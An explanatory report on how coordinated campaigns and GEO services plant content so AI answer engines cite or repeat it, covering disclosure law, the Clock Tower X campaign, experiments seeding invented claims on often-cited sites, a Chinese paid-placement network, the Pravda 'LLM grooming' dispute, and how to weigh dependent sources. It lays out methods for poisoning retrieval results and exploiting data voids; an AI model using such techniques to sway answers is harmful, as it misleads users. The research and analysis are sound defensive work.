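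Coordination is a normal part of politics. Parties give their candidates the same talking points, and charities ask supporters to write to legislators on the same day. Few people object if they can see who is organizing the effort. Critics of astroturfing campaigns usually object that the organizers hide who they are, as when intelligence agents pose as voters. Disclosure is therefore an obvious remedy, and consumer law has long required it of advertisers.

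### What advertisers have to disclose

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects people who endorse a product to disclose any material connection to its seller. A connection is material if it might affect how much weight the audience gives the endorsement. Payment, free products, employment and family ties can qualify if the audience would not expect them. The disclosure must be hard to miss and easy to understand. The secretly paid nurse does not meet this standard even if her review is accurate, and the manufacturer can also be liable.

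An FTC rule adopted in August 2024 bans fake consumer reviews, including AI-generated reviews attributed to customers who do not exist. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and it restricts undisclosed reviews by a company's managers and employees. Courts can impose civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation on companies that break the rule knowingly.

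One provision prohibits a company from presenting a site it controls as a source of independent reviews of a product category that includes its own products. The manufacturer with forty websites would break this rule if it presented them as independent reviewers, even if their content were accurate. The provision would probably not apply if the sites only contained instructions for measuring blood pressure, with no mention of their owner, even though an engine might still count them as forty sources.

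The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits some forms of disguised advertising in all circumstances. A trader may not pay for editorial content that promotes a product without making the payment clear, and may not pose as a consumer. Amendments that have applied since May 2022 also ban commissioning fake reviews and showing search results without disclosing paid advertisements or payments for higher rankings.

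The last ban usually doesn't cover GEO, because the shop pays an agency for that work. The company that runs the engine receives nothing and may not know about the payment, so it has no paid ranking to disclose. The duty to disclose falls on the shop and on whoever publishes its promotion.

China also requires advertisements to be identifiable. In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an article about the contest over AI recommendations, Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association argues that existing law applies to deceptive GEO. The Advertising Law covers false advertising and advertising that people cannot recognize as such, while the Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers misleading users and maliciously damaging a rival's reputation.

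By June 2026, a few months after a consumer-rights broadcast exposed the trade in planted material, the Cyberspace Administration of China had made "AI data poisoning" a priority of a national campaign against abuses of AI. In the Beijing Youth Daily article, Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, proposes a simple test of whether the material contains false information. The paid nurse would pass this or any other test for falsehood, but her employer could still be breaking a rule that requires advertising to be identifiable.

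Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, expects evidence to be the harder problem. A single article may look like ordinary promotion, and only the whole batch reveals a common plan. An engine's answers also change, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce the one that misled a customer. To avoid blame, the brand can point to its agency, the agency can call its work content optimization, and the AI company can say it passively collected what was online. Beijing Youth Daily also found that some agencies that offered to influence models' answers before the broadcast now advertise "source management" instead.

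These rules deal mainly with trade. Neither the FTC's rule on reviews nor the European ban on traders who pose as consumers would apply to a hundred invented citizens praising a government.

### Wikipedia's extra safeguard

Wen and colleagues list encyclopedic sources among the outside platforms that GEO agencies target because models are likely to cite them. Wikipedia is one such source, and its host, the Wikimedia Foundation, has required paid editors since 2014 to disclose their employer, client and any other relevant affiliation. The rule covers governments and campaign groups as well as businesses.

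The English Wikipedia also has a conflict-of-interest guideline, which strongly discourages people from directly editing articles about themselves, their employers or their clients. It asks them to propose changes on the article's discussion page, where an editor with no stake can decide. An employee who finds a wrong accuracy figure in the article on the company's monitor can therefore openly request a correction.

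An uninvolved editor's decision does more for readers than a paid editor's disclosure. The paid editor may disclose the connection on a profile page, on a discussion page or in the short summary attached to an edit. These are all separate from the article, so a typical reader won't see the disclosure, and an engine that retrieves the article won't pick it up. The uninvolved editor's decision still protects people who never see the disclosure, because it affects what the article says.

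People can evade both steps by hiding that they are being paid. In 2015 Wikipedia's volunteers uncovered a network, named Orangemoody after one of its accounts, that had secretly written articles for money. They blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles. Some of the operators had approached businesses whose draft articles other editors had rejected and offered to get the drafts published for a fee.

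### A labeled campaign written for chatbots

A campaign for the Israeli government shows how much a label can achieve when the sponsor discloses its role. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a US law from 1938, requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign governments to register, file their contracts and label the material they distribute. Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered on September 18, 2025. Its direct client was Havas, an international media company working for Israel. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) values the contract at $6 million through the end of 2025.

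The contract that Clock Tower X filed with the Justice Department calls for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to Responsible Statecraft and the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*. GPT is the family of models behind ChatGPT. Most of the contract concerns more familiar publicity. It calls for at least 80% of the content to suit young audiences on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, and for at least 50 million impressions a month.

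The $46.5 million contract value reported in Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) is a poor measure of how much Israel spent on trying to influence chatbots. A filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists $4.5 million a month from April to October 2026, or $31.5 million in all, under "Digital Advertising". The filing describes the work as a nationwide campaign against antisemitism and does not mention AI.

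The firm set up at least 11 websites, with names such as Allyvia, Justorium and Fact Signal. The Washington Examiner found that the sites looked at first glance as if independent organizations ran them, but that all of them disclosed that Clock Tower X ran them for the State of Israel. The U.S. Department of Justice lists 38 filings of the firm's informational materials between May 29 and August 2, 2026. Parscale told the newspaper that the filings showed a commitment to transparency.

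Scott Stouffer, founder of Market Brew, which worked on the sites, defends the method in Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). He says that nobody can persuade AI systems directly, and that structuring and sourcing information well only makes it "eligible" for them to use. His description would fit an honest publisher equally well, but it omits that one client was behind all the sites.

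The sites name their sponsor, so the campaign is not astroturfing in the strict sense. But readers who don't reach the bottom of the page may still take the eleven names for eleven organizations. In the filed copy of an Allyvia article, Clock Tower X's *Israel’s Next Step* (2026), the disclosure is at the end of a five-page printout, below the conclusion and the copyright line. Drop Site News reports that most of the sites average only a few hundred visitors a month, so few people would see the disclosure there.

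Chatbots do not always cite the sites. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them, and Axios found none of them cited when it searched ChatGPT using language from one of the sites. But when Drop Site News asked whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia.org as its top source. Microsoft Copilot also cited the firm's sites. These tests used only a few prompts on different engines, so they show that chatbots can cite the sites but not how often they do.

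Allyvia's page included the disclosure, but a one-word answer is too short to repeat it. A user who sees "Allyvia.org" in a list of sources cannot tell from the name who paid for the page.

An engine can lose a label without anyone deciding to remove it. If the engine splits pages into passages, as Kim and colleagues' replica does, the sentence about who distributed an article may end up in its own passage. That passage is irrelevant to most questions, so it would probably miss the cutoff, and the model would receive the article's argument without the disclosure.

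A second site raises the problem of where a disclosure appears. Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, whose pro-Israel content came from Havas and an advertising agency called Piro. Filings under FARA disclose the arrangement, but a reader or engine that finds an article by an "institute" has little reason to look for them in a Justice Department database.

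### Putting the label on the answer

Wen and colleagues propose that the companies running answer engines add a label to the answer itself when the model's input includes material with a commercial connection, or when the answer cites such material to support an important claim. They also want policymakers to extend FTC-style disclosure rules to answer engines, so that undisclosed commercial influence in an answer could count as deceptive marketing.

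To decide when to show a label, the engine would check for unambiguous signals, including links that earn a commission, the "sponsored" tag that Google asks publishers to use, and machine-readable information about funding. The sentence at the foot of Clock Tower X's pages would be an equally clear signal because it is the same on every page. But the proposal concerns commercial ties, so it would need to cover political sponsors before a label appeared on the Perplexity answer.

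Wen and colleagues discuss the objection that such labels would often be wrong. A detector that catches more sponsored answers will usually mislabel more unsponsored ones too. Suppose an engine writes 10,000 answers, of which 500 rely on a sponsored source. The table uses invented detection rates to compare a narrow detector, which reacts only to explicit markers, with a broad one that also reacts to promotional language.

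| | Broad detector | Narrow detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored answers it labels | 400 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Other answers it labels by mistake | 950 of 9,500 | 38 of 9,500 |
| Share of its labels that are correct | 30% | 80% |

The broad detector is wrong in 70% of the cases it labels as sponsored, because unsponsored answers are so much more common. Users might learn to ignore it, and honest publishers could fairly complain. Wen and colleagues accept the trade-off and prefer the narrow detector. They recommend setting its threshold using answers whose status is already known, publishing its error rates and recalibrating it as publishers change their tactics.

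The narrow detector has a different weakness. It relies on explicit markers, which come from publishers who disclose, so the 350 sponsored answers it misses are not a random selection. A shop that tags its paid links would get a label, but the nurse who hides her payment would not, and users might take the missing label as a sign of independence. Labels that depend on disclosure could therefore make it more advantageous to hide a commercial motive. Wen and colleagues also want engines to penalize covert promotion, which requires some way of finding it.

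Labels may also make people distrust accurate information. Wen and colleagues cite research suggesting that disclosure reduces credibility on average, and that this reduction is only weakly related to whether the message is true. A manufacturer's page may be the best source for the size of its own cuff, and a warning beside that fact could send the user to a worse source. Wen and colleagues suggest adding a brief note that a commercial signal does not make a claim incorrect, and testing how wording and placement affect users' understanding and trust.

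The label could also identify which part of the answer it applies to. "The manufacturer paid for the review cited in the second sentence" lets the user discount that review and keep the rest, whereas "Contains sponsored content" casts doubt on the whole answer.

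## What coordinated campaigns have done to AI answers

Labels on sponsored answers would be of little use if campaigns seldom changed what AI answer engines write. Researchers and journalists have tested whether they do by publishing invented claims and by tracing the sources behind real answers. Their results are easy to overstate, because an engine can cite a page without repeating its claims, and a person can read a claim without believing it. Most of the evidence is about which pages engines cite, some is about whether they repeat the claims, and very little is about whether people believe them.

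### An invented championship

Early in 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write, and within a day Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating its claim, though Claude did not.

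Germain also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. During a Scientific American podcast interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host searched for them, and AI Overviews described two of them as real.

Nobody else had written about either subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show almost no searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, which made the topic easy to dominate. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that put her first, the chatbot still named Germain. He thinks his claim had more support by then, because several blogs had mentioned it and his BBC article had repeated it while explaining that it was false.

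MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) reports a similar test with a more ordinary product. The marketer Deana Burke invented a deodorant and promoted it with a three-page website and one newsletter article. Three weeks later, ChatGPT and other models began recommending it. Deodorant is a crowded category, but a narrow enough question about it may have few competing answers.

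### Ten engines and an invented protocol

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a larger and better controlled test at Fudan University in China. They first asked ten answer engines the same 120 questions and recorded 17,211 citations of 6,356 websites. Some engines relied heavily on a few sites. Wenxin, which belongs to the Chinese search company Baidu, took 70.8% of its citations from its top 20 sites, compared with 20.5% for DeepSeek. Baidu's own sites received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their share among the other engines.

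Many frequently cited sites let members of the public publish. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 of them, and found low or moderate obstacles to doing both on 15. An engine may therefore favor a site with no control over who writes for it.

The researchers then published 27 articles on sites that the engines often cited. Nine were about the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an imaginary way of managing spacecraft fuel tanks. Nine promoted an imaginary keyboard, and nine argued that AI would soon replace junior programmers. Every article contained markers, which were invented names, phrases or figures that the researchers had first searched for and not found in the engines' answers or on the web. A marker in a later answer would show that the engine had used the article's text, whether or not it cited the article.

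Eight of the ten engines cited an article about the protocol within seven days. Over that week, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers on the three topics cited one of the articles, and 7.5% contained a marker. The percentages in the table are higher because they exclude each engine's answers from before the day it first cited an article on that topic.

| Topic | Engines that cited an article | Answers that cited one | Answers that repeated a marker |
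|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| AI replacing junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

How often an assistant cited the articles was a poor guide to how often it repeated a marker. Perplexity cited the articles in 37.1% of its answers about the protocol but never repeated a marker. Doubao, an assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, cited them in 85.7% of its answers and repeated a marker in 65.7%.

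Liu and colleagues deleted all the articles after day 11. Doubao kept citing the deleted articles about the protocol until the test ended on day 15, probably because it was using stored copies. A publisher who withdraws a false claim may therefore have to wait for the engines to stop citing it.

The researchers also checked whether someone could buy this kind of exposure. They paid a GEO company $14 to promote an invented imaging technique, and within 28 minutes the company had placed 13 posts on five sites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its markers. The test involved a single purchase on a subject that nobody else had written about, so it shows that the service can work but not how often it does.

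### Where publication did little

The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a theme park, a toy and a soymilk stall, and published three posts about each. Nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one answer. The tenth, a box for storing fragrances, appeared in none of its 210 answers, apparently because the engines misread its name. Of all 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. DeepSeek did not cite a post on any of the ten topics.

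Where an article appeared also made a large difference. Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations and placed one of each pair on a site that the engines often cited and the other on a site that they rarely or never cited. In every pair, the article on the often-cited site appeared in an answer first. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 posts before any engine used one. Forty posts on the researchers' own WordPress site received no citations within a week.

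Yet the articles Germain and Burke published on their own websites succeeded. Germain was a working journalist, and Burke also published on a newsletter platform and waited three weeks. Liu and colleagues waited only one week, so their result does not show that engines ignore self-published pages in general.

Publishing more articles on one often-cited site increased citations, but less than proportionally. An invented device with one article received 24 citations, while another with 20 articles received 128. Each number of articles was tested with a different device, so some of the difference may have come from the devices themselves. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles, no matter how many were published.

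The researchers avoided health, finance and politics for ethical reasons. Engines may handle those subjects more cautiously, and false answers about them can do users more harm.

### A commercial network in China

Researchers can trace a claim to its source when the topic is invented, but most companies promote real products that other people have also written about. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial network that promotes such products on Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai, three Chinese publishing platforms. No list of the network's accounts existed, so the researchers started with two articles they had paid for and traced the network from there.

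1. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO seller. The accounts that published these articles became the starting points on Bilibili and 360kuai.
2. They collected each account's other articles and had a language model pick out the names of likely clients from the titles.
3. They kept only names that ordinary writers would rarely mention, and searched the platforms for other accounts that used those names in titles.
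4. They accepted an account if it had been active in 2025 or later and showed at least one of three signs of coordination. It might promote several clients, share a title with another account promoting the same client, or write about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.
5. They repeated the process with the accepted accounts, and began the search on Baijiahao with client names they had found on Bilibili.

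This produced 3,755 accounts. Tang and colleagues collected articles from about half of them and excluded the genuine news outlets, leaving 1,985 accounts with 466,357 articles that looked like paid placements.

The number of placements is inferred. Apart from the two purchased articles, nobody saw a payment, and only 11% of the placements named an identified client in the title. The researchers classified the rest by title wording, a text classifier, or the account's history. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with the labels 89% of the time.

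A person who had not seen the three signs judged 72 accounts from their articles and considered 65 of them part of the network and seven independent. The rule accepted 60 of the 65 as part of the network, but also five of the seven independent accounts, so 92.3% of the accounts it accepted were correct. Accepting all 72 without any test would have been correct 90.3% of the time. The check therefore provides little evidence of how well the rule avoids counting independent writers as part of the network, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small to tell.

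The evidence of coordination across the whole network is more convincing. For the typical lesser-known client on Bilibili, in 61.5% of the weeks when one account wrote about the client, other accounts did too. When the researchers randomly shifted each account's posting dates, the figure fell to 29.4%. The pattern remained after they removed accounts that had been included only because they posted at the same time as others, so the selection rule did not create it.

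These accounts have few followers, with a median of nine on Bilibili. In the main group there, 68% of accounts published a promotional article as their first post. The network mostly advertised ordinary goods and services, but among placements for lesser-known clients, 17% were for health products and 14% for financial services. The share of articles that ranked or recommended products rose from 16% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search.

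### The network's pages in AI answers

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine engines questions that the network's articles seemed designed to answer, such as which brand of road bike is best. They could open 1,580 of the pages the engines cited. They reported three figures for how many of those pages came from the network, because the count depends on the standard of proof.

| What counts as a network page | All nine engines | Wenxin | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
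|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known network account wrote it | 4.5% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| The above, plus likely copies and matching bylines | 7.2% | 22% | 0% | 2% |
| The above, plus any page that names the client | 20% | 38% | 16% | 5% |

The 20% figure is an upper limit because it includes honest reviews and news reports that mention a client. Tang and colleagues conclude that every engine they tested cited the network's articles, but for ChatGPT only the loosest standard supports this. They also tested ChatGPT through older GPT-4o models, which may behave differently from the current ones. The lower figures could be underestimates because the researchers had not found every account.

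The researchers chose questions that the network was targeting, so these percentages don't describe AI answers in general. The network's pages would presumably be much rarer among the sources for a question about an unrelated topic, such as photosynthesis.

A second test recorded which brands were named in 334 answers from eight engines, covering 14 clients with long-running campaigns. The answers named the client 52% of the time and a leading brand in the same category 68% of the time. A campaign may help a small company come this close to the market leader, but these rates alone don't show that it does.

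The test cannot establish that, because nobody knows how often the engines would have named these companies without a campaign. Suppose shops and reviewers already write about Monitor B when its manufacturer buys a thousand articles. If engines then name Monitor B in half of their answers, the articles may have made a large difference or none. To measure the effect, researchers would need to ask the engines the same questions before and after a campaign, or randomly assign companies to start their campaigns at different times and compare the results.

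Other results are similarly inconclusive. Answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page mentioned it and 15% of the time otherwise, but a company with plenty of genuine coverage would produce the same pattern. Clients that had bought more articles did not appear in more answers, which could mean extra articles achieve little or that companies with poor visibility buy more of them. Even the gap between clients and leading brands could be due to chance, since there were only 14 questions.

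Starting in June 2024, a network of 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming one bicycle maker, many of which called it the king in a supposed hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers, and Gemini repeated it from one of the network's articles. Google's AI Overviews instead named an established rival as king and attributed the bicycle maker's title to commercial promotion.

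### A television exposé and a closed forum

China's state broadcaster brought the trade to wide attention on March 15, 2026, in its annual consumer rights program. According to Beijing Youth Daily, someone entered the details of a nonexistent smart wristband into a GEO system, which wrote promotional articles and published them online. Some AI engines then recommended the wristband. The newspaper also describes an obscure liquor brand that several engines listed among China's ten best, after articles on minor websites rated it above the famous brands Moutai and Wuliangye.

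The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) relays a report about a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month package from a seller that used AI to write articles and thousands of accounts to post them. The manufacturer appeared at the top of several assistants' lists of recommended boilers. Such cases reach the news because the campaigns worked, so they don't show how often clients pay for campaigns that fail.

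The network that Tang and colleagues studied kept operating after the broadcast, with about as many accounts publishing promotional articles each month as before, but the style of the articles changed. Titles promising a ranking fell from 50% of the main Bilibili accounts' placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common. The sellers may have been avoiding attention, or their clients may have wanted something different.

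A campaign on Reddit damaged a forum, though there is no proof that it changed an AI answer. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that the moderators of r/Biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said that companies selling gray-market peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, were posting covertly so that AI engines would pick up their messages. The moderators knew their forum well, but they did not measure what the engines repeated. The ban also kept out people with honest questions about these treatments.

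### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known political case concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that spreads pro-Kremlin claims. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a report for the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) put its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. They tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. The chatbots identified the claim as disinformation in 48.2% of answers and were inconclusive in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

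NewsGuard concluded that the network was publishing falsehoods to influence AI models rather than human readers, a tactic now called "LLM grooming". As evidence of this aim, Sadeghi and Blachez quote a Moscow-based propagandist who told Russian officials that such material could "change worldwide AI". His remark doesn't show whether anyone had done so.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, offered a different explanation based on data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have barely covered. When someone asks about one of these topics, an engine may use a poor source because it can find nothing better.

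Researchers in Manchester and Bern ran 13 prompts on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times in each city, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, or 8%, and only four of those used the link to support the claim. Most of the others included a warning that the claim was doubtful, but about a third presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports.

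How often the answers linked to the Pravda network depended on the type of prompt. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, and 14 of the 160 answers to them linked to the network. Another five matched very specific stories that only Pravda had covered, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of the 160 answers to those linked to it. The other three concerned claims that well-known media had already debunked, and none of the 96 answers to those linked to it.

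Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for choosing obscure questions and for not publishing all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers. They also accuse it of counting answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it. This last accusation is less persuasive because the breakdown in The Decoder lists debunked claims separately, but outsiders cannot settle it without the classification rules.

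NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and Alyukov and colleagues tested four, with mostly different prompts, so their rates measure different things and do not contradict each other. Both studies built their prompts from known falsehoods, so neither estimates how often ordinary users see Pravda's claims.

Their explanations are also compatible. Alyukov and colleagues reason that if grooming worked, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to every type of prompt. That would be reasonable to expect if the network had changed what the models learned in training. But the *Additional methodological details appendix* (2025) explains that the chatbots could also search the web. A propagandist who relies on web search would expect to succeed mainly where other sources are missing. Ridl, an online journal about Russia, also argues that the data-void findings do not contradict NewsGuard's.

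Propaganda in an AI answer does not prove that anyone targeted AI systems. Lawfare describes how stories from Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation, spread through fringe websites until they reached search results and then AI systems. An operation designed to fool human readers could reach AI answers the same way.

Later work has not resolved the dispute. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an October investigation of chatbots that cite Russian state media, said that hostile states may be targeting data voids, which combines the two explanations. A month later, an informal test described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found no Pravda links. ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two false claims from NewsGuard's report and linked to fact-checkers. By then the report had drawn attention to those claims, so the gaps in coverage may have closed.

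### What is known about users

Liu and colleagues did not test whether anyone believed the answers, and Tang and colleagues examined only what the engines wrote. The closest thing to evidence of harm comes from online fraud. Android Authority summarizes a Guardian report that ChatGPT directed shoppers to fake copies of well-known stores. One copied Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer that went into administration in January 2026 and no longer exists as a separate company. People who placed orders lost money and exposed their payment details.

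These buyers plainly believed the shops were real. But the account does not show how many of them came from ChatGPT, or whether the fraudsters built the sites with AI in mind. The buyers could have found the same pages through an ordinary search engine.

### Obscure questions within familiar subjects

In the tests, obscure topics were generally the easiest to influence. The invented protocol reached eight engines and the debate about programmers only three, although Liu and colleagues caution that these topics also differed in the kinds of questions users would ask. Existing information can also limit a funded campaign. When Tang and colleagues asked whether a stock-advice company in the network was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned its regulatory penalties, even though some answers cited articles defending the company.

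Promotional claims also reached answers about familiar subjects such as liquor and bicycles, so obscurity does not fully explain why such claims get through. Tang and colleagues found that engines named the network's clients in at least 79% of answers about exam preparation and home storage devices, but in no more than 17% of answers about cat food and air conditioners. They checked whether clients did worse in categories with a dominant brand and found no clear difference, so the reason for the gap remains unknown.

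A familiar subject may contain obscure questions. An AI engine may find many independent tests of which blood-pressure monitor is most accurate, but only one manufacturer's page on which model suits people whose hands shake. A seller can also invent a term that nobody else uses, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately. When only one company has written about a question, a single page can determine the answer, whether or not the company is honest.

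## When agreement between sources is evidence

When many pages give the same answer to a question, their agreement is often a good reason to believe it, but how good depends on where each page got its information. If ten shops say that Monitor B is accurate, but all ten copied the claim from the manufacturer's brochure, someone who reads all ten pages learns only what the brochure says.

### Why ten copies are not ten witnesses

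Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much copying matters. In its simplest form it multiplies odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a tester calls a monitor accurate 75% of the time if it is accurate and 25% of the time if it isn't. If we start from even odds, one favorable report raises the odds that the monitor is accurate to 3 to 1, and four independent favorable reports raise them to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1. But if three of the four reports copied the first, they would repeat its verdict whether or not the monitor was accurate, so the odds would stay at 3 to 1.

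Many publishers fall between these extremes. Suppose each of the other three publishers has an 80% chance of copying the first page and otherwise tests the monitor. If the first page is favorable, the chance that another page is favorable is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95 if the monitor is accurate, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85 if it isn't. Each extra favorable page multiplies the odds that the monitor is accurate by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12.

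| How the other three pages came about | Odds that the monitor is accurate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each publisher tested the monitor | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| Each had an 80% chance of copying | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| All three copied | 3 to 1 | 75% |

Frequent agreement between two websites does not prove that either copied the other, because independent sources can agree most of the time. Two careful testers who are each right five times out of six will usually give the same verdict, because both are usually right. The philosopher Zach Barnett therefore defines independence in *Belief Dependence* (2019) by supposing first that the claim is true, and then that it is false. In each case, learning one person's opinion should not change the probability of the other's.

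For numerical estimates, such as measurements of a monitor's average error, a standard formula gives the number of independent sources that a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of n sources have an average correlation of r, the sources count as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent sources. This is their effective number. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging n unrelated estimates of equal quality divides the variance by n, while averaging correlated ones divides it only by the effective number. Twenty sources with a correlation of 0.9 count as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent sources. Adding more hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.11 here.

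An average correlation does not show which sources depend on one another. Suppose ten of the twenty pages repeat one test and the other ten each report a separate test. Of the 190 pairs of pages, 45 share errors, so r is 0.24 and the effective number is 3.6. An engine that recognized the ten copies and counted them once would have 11 independent tests. Knowing which pages share an origin is therefore much more useful than knowing only that some were copied.

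### Repeating a claim after checking it

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that when followers believe whatever their guru says, their agreement doesn't change the odds that the guru is right, because they would agree either way. David Coady objected that people usually choose which expert to rely on, and that this choice can itself be evidence. In 2013 Jennifer Lackey rejected the general principle that an opinion adds no support if it depends entirely on someone else's.

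Barnett explains the dispute with a story about a logic exam. A student who plans to cheat sees that Anna has given one answer while Beth and Chad have given another. All three are equally good at logic, so the student has reason to side with the majority, unless Chad copied Beth. Lackey points out that this story leaves out how Chad copied. He might have worked through Beth's answer before accepting it, or at least considered whether she was reliable. In either case, his agreement seems to be some evidence that the answer is right.

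Repeating a claim after checking it adds evidence, but less than reaching the same answer separately. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate the difference for Chad's check. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, so the odds that her answer is right are 5 to 1. Chad has a 50% chance of finding and correcting a mistake, and never changes a right answer. He is then twice as likely to agree with Beth if she is right than if she is wrong, so his agreement raises the odds to 10 to 1. If he had solved the problem separately and were as reliable as Beth, his agreement would have raised them to 25 to 1.

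Chad's check adds evidence only if it could have led him to disagree. Barnett proposes that one opinion is completely dependent on another if someone who knew how the people involved worked could have predicted the first with certainty from the second. If Chad always double-checks but never changes an answer, his agreement with Beth is predictable and adds nothing. Similarly, a magazine that turns down half of the false press releases it receives adds support to a release by printing it, but a website that prints every release under the heading "fact-checked" adds none.

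Lackey had a different explanation for why blind copying adds nothing. Someone who copies without thinking would copy nonsense too, so Chad would not be Beth's equal as a thinker, and Lackey's argument concerned only equals. Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is equally rational. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, while one person judges by its head movements. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies them. When the millions say "male" and the one person says "female", an onlooker should consider both answers equally likely, because everyone who used the strut was bound to give the same answer.

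His test also covers dependence on a group. Someone who polls three reliable friends and adopts the majority view may be more reliable than any of them, but adds nothing for a person who already knows what all three think. Likewise, a "best monitors" article that only tallies other reviews can be a useful source on its own, but it adds nothing for an engine that has already read those reviews.

Lackey and Barnett both accept that a genuine check adds evidence, so they disagree less than it first appears. But an AI engine can seldom tell from a page how its author checked a claim, or what the author would have done if the check had failed.

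### Coordinated publication and shared evidence

None of the people in the chicken example needed to communicate with one another. Publishers can likewise rely on the same evidence without coordinating, and those who do coordinate may still each contribute their own evidence.

| | Separate evidence | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers coordinate | Four laboratories test a monitor separately and agree to publish on the same day | A manufacturer places one test on forty websites |
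| Publishers do not coordinate | Four laboratories publish when they are ready | Forty journalists, unknown to one another, report the same press release |

An engine that discounted every coordinated publication would give the four laboratories too little weight. The forty journalists have done nothing dishonest, but an engine that checked only for coordination would wrongly count them as forty sources.

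An organizer can still weaken separate evidence by choosing which of it appears, as in the earlier example of recruiting only volunteers whose monitors had failed.

Dependence also varies from claim to claim. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) point out in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that two articles can share a measurement for one claim and contain separate evidence for another. Two reviews might both take a monitor's accuracy from the manufacturer, but test the cuff's comfort on different groups of people. The reviews then count as one source on accuracy and two on comfort, so permanently labeling the two websites "dependent" would be too crude.

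### Finding copiers by their mistakes

Database researchers faced the same problem when they combined records from many websites. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) points out that shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared truths. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources often agree on the right answer but rarely make the same error.

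In one example, five sources list where five computer scientists work. Only Source 1 is right about all five scientists. Sources 4 and 5 copied Source 3, making a mistake in one entry.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
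| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
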